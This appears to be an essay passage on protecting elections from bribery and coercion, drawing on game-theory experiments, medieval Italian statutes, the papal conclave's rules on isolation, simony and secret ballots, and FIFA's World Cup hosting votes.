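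Buying more votes than a majority requires saves money only if electors do not care much who wins. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) gives an example with seven voters, a simple majority rule and a rival willing to spend 12. If the voters are nearly indifferent, the cheapest plan is to buy all seven for 25, since buying only four would cost 52. If each voter needs almost 20 to overcome a dislike of the proposal, the cheapest plan is to buy four for 128.

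In a test of the theory, students in Zurich played the buyers and a computer played the voters. The students bought more votes when voters were closer to indifferent, as predicted, but often not the exact number predicted. In one case where winning was profitable but expensive, about a third of the first buyers offered nothing. The predictions were less accurate when both buyers made their offers at the same time, which is probably closer to how secret bribery works.

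Adding electors gives little protection against competing buyers. Under a simple majority, the formula gives a price of 1.67W for five electors and 1.99W for 133, if the first outsider buys everyone. A two-thirds quota raises the price for 133 to 2.96W. *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* finds that a larger body can be easier to buy when interest groups compete, though not when there is only one buyer. It also finds that a secret ballot works against competing buyers but much less well against a single one.

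### Hiding the electors and shutting them in

Medieval cities could not calculate these prices, but they knew that outsiders needed time and the electors' names to influence a vote. Uckelman and Uckelman's *Strategy and Manipulation in Medieval Elections* describes several of their rules. In twelfth-century Pistoia, electors swore to form no pacts, take no bribes and obey no power outside the city. Bologna and Siena required electors to vote immediately after they were chosen, which left little time to bribe them. Venice took this further with its chain of committees.

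Vicenza's statute of 1264 shows how one predictable step can weaken such a system. The city had twelve elders. For eight of the seats, the master of each guild proposed four of its members, and a council chose one of them. For the other four, the council drew eight electors by lot, and they proposed four men from each quarter of the city. Uckelman and Uckelman calculate that the lot made these four seats extremely expensive to buy, and that gaining seven guild seats would have taken 21 bribes. But the rules as they quote them suggest a cheaper method. A corrupt guild master could propose four friends of the briber, so that any choice the council made would suit the briber. Seven bribes might therefore have bought seven of the twelve seats.

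Short notice protects electors only if they can decide quickly. Electors who learn of their role on the morning of the vote have no time to investigate the candidates, which is acceptable if they already know them all, as Venice's nobles did. Otherwise, it is better to isolate the electors and give them time to investigate.

Isolation matters most for threats, which are even cheaper than bribes because a threat that works never has to be carried out. A secret ballot protects individual electors, but an outsider can still threaten to punish all of them if the wrong person wins. In 1378 a crowd in Rome demanded a Roman or at least an Italian pope, and the cardinals who chose Urban VI later said they had acted out of fear.

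The Vatican's conclave law of 1996 cuts electors off from telephones, letters, newspapers, radio and television. Technicians search the Sistine Chapel for hidden recording equipment, doctors and kitchen staff need approval to be there, and people who happen to meet a cardinal may not speak to him. Outsiders therefore cannot change their offers in response to the latest ballot. But the law also made the cardinals wait at least 15 days after a pope's death for absent colleagues, which gave outsiders time to make offers before the conclave began.

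Isolation also keeps out useful information, such as a new and serious accusation against a candidate. A smaller body could let its electors send questions outside through one official, who would give the answers to all of them at once.

Governments used to influence the conclave openly. Several Catholic monarchies claimed the right to veto a candidate, and Austria used it in 1903 against Cardinal Mariano Rampolla. Pius X, who won that election, banned the veto the next year. Under the 1996 law, a cardinal who passes on a government's objection incurs excommunication, even if he presents it as "a simple desire".

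### Bribes and pacts among the electors

Locking the doors doesn't stop electors from bribing each other. In church law, buying or selling a sacred office is called simony. A church council decided in 1139 that anyone ordained through simony must lose the office. For papal elections, the conclave law instead automatically excommunicates everyone guilty of simony but leaves the election valid.

The rule that bribery does not void a papal election lets a man who bought the papacy keep it, which weakens the deterrent. But if bribery did void an election, a losing faction could challenge any pope by alleging it, and an outsider could undo an election by bribing one cardinal and then confessing. The church has more reason than most institutions to fear having two rival leaders. A body with an independent court could let the court void an election, but only within a short period afterwards and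 only if the bribed votes could have changed the result. If a winner received four votes, one of them bought, and the quota was three, the result would stand.

The law also forbids cardinals to promise votes while a pope is alive, to make any pact that obliges them to give or refuse someone their vote, or to agree in advance on what the winner will do as pope. All such promises are void. The cardinals may still exchange views during the vacancy.

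The line between exchanging views and making a pact is unclear. A cardinal who says he will support the front-runner on the next ballot may be giving his opinion or making an offer. The secret ballot probably does more than the penalties to discourage pacts. If 45 cardinals agree to support a man and he gets 41 votes, they know that at least four broke their word, but not which ones.

Banning every pact also removes a defence against outsiders, because the fine that would defeat a pivotal bribe depends on an agreement about how to vote. A committee worried about outside bribes could allow one public agreement, the same for all members, that anyone who takes a bribe must pay back several times its value. The agreement would punish corruption without telling members whom to support.

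### Secrecy against checking the count

Hiding votes from a briber also hides them from anyone who wants to check the result. The conclave therefore has electors check one another. It draws three cardinals by lot to count the votes and three more to check the count. Each elector disguises his handwriting and carries his folded ballot to the altar where everyone can see it. If the number of ballots differs from the number of electors, the counters burn them all and the cardinals vote again. Two ballots that appear to come from the same elector count as one vote if they carry the same name, and neither counts if the names differ.

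After the check, the cardinals burn the ballots and any notes they made of the totals. One record of the totals goes to the new pope in a sealed envelope, which nobody may open without a pope's permission. Burning the ballots prevents an elector from proving to a briber how he voted, but it also prevents anyone from proving a miscount. The signed ballots used until 1945 could expose an elector who voted for himself, but they also put each elector's name on the same paper as his choice.

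An elector can also make a ballot identifiable without signing it. The conclave makes this harder by voiding any ballot with more than one name. Ranked ballots make it much easier. With ten candidates, an elector who puts X first can arrange the other nine in 362,880 ways, so a briber could give each elector a different order and look for it among the published ballots. A body that ranks its candidates should therefore publish totals, not individual ballots.

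Open voting makes fraud harder but exposes electors to pressure from the people they live with. The nuns of the San Zaccaria convent in Venice once voted aloud in turn for an abbess after the prioress had voted in secret. If a nun left the choice to the others, her vote went to whoever was leading. Uckelman and Uckelman note that this let later voters hide their opinions, which may have reduced conflict. By the end of the sixteenth century, the convent's 34 voters used a secret ballot.

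### A second body

A designer can also require a second body to approve the winner, as the IETF does. Dal Bó likens adding bodies with a veto to raising the quota, because an outsider has to win over all of them. If five electors and five confirmers each decide by majority, an outsider who pays by result has to bribe six people instead of three. But pivotal bribes could work on both bodies if both vote openly, so the second should vote in secret or require near-unanimity.

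The second body also becomes a target. In the crusader states of the late twelfth century, church electors often proposed two names for a bishopric or other high office, and the king chose one. Anyone who could influence the king then needed only to get onto the list. Pope Celestine III condemned the practice in 1191 because it gave too much power to the ruler or patriarch. If the second body can reject a candidate but not choose between several, as at the IETF, outsiders have less reason to court it.

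### The World Cup votes

Enlarging the electorate makes bribery harder to hide. If each person who receives an offer has a 5% chance of reporting it, an outsider who approaches three electors has a 14% chance of exposure, and one who approaches 89 has a 99% chance. The theory of pivotal bribes leaves out this risk, which grows when a briber approaches more people than the quota requires.

FIFA, which governs world football, enlarged its electorate after a scandal. Its 24-member executive committee used to choose the hosts of the men's World Cup by secret ballot. In 2004 it chose South Africa over Morocco for the 2010 tournament by 14 votes to 10. Chuck Blazer, an American member, admitted in a US court in 2013 that he and others on the committee had agreed to accept bribes over that choice. A US indictment in 2015 alleged that three members had agreed to support South Africa in return for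 $10 million. Morocco would have won 13 to 11 if those three had voted for it. South Africa denied bribery and said the money was meant for football development in the Caribbean.

The secret ballot did not prevent the alleged deal, because the three could promise their votes together and everyone could see who won. According to the indictment, the money arrived about four years after the vote, and Blazer received around $750,000 of the $1 million he expected. Electors who sell their votes cannot sue if the buyer pays less than promised.

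On one day in 2010, the committee chose Russia to host in 2018 and Qatar to host in 2022. Only 22 members voted, because FIFA had suspended two after undercover reporters filmed them discussing money in connection with their votes. US prosecutors alleged in 2020 that several voters had taken bribes to support Russia or Qatar. Both countries denied this.

In 2013 FIFA gave the choice of men's World Cup host to its congress, where each of the 211 current national associations has one vote. In 2018 the congress chose a joint bid by the United States, Canada and Mexico over Morocco by 134 votes to 65, and FIFA published each association's vote. This let supporters check what their own association had done, but also let governments see who had helped them. Before the vote, President Donald Trump had publicly asked why the United States should support countries that lobbied against its bid.

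The reform did not give the congress control over which bids it would consider. In 2023 FIFA's council, the 37-member body that replaced the executive committee, chose a single joint bid for 2030 and limited the 2034 contest to Asia and Oceania. Associations had less than a month to come forward, and only Saudi Arabia did. In December 2024 the congress approved both bids by applause. An outsider who wants to host the tournament now has more reason to influence the council than the congress, so a larger electorate protects the choice only if it also helps decide who the candidates are.
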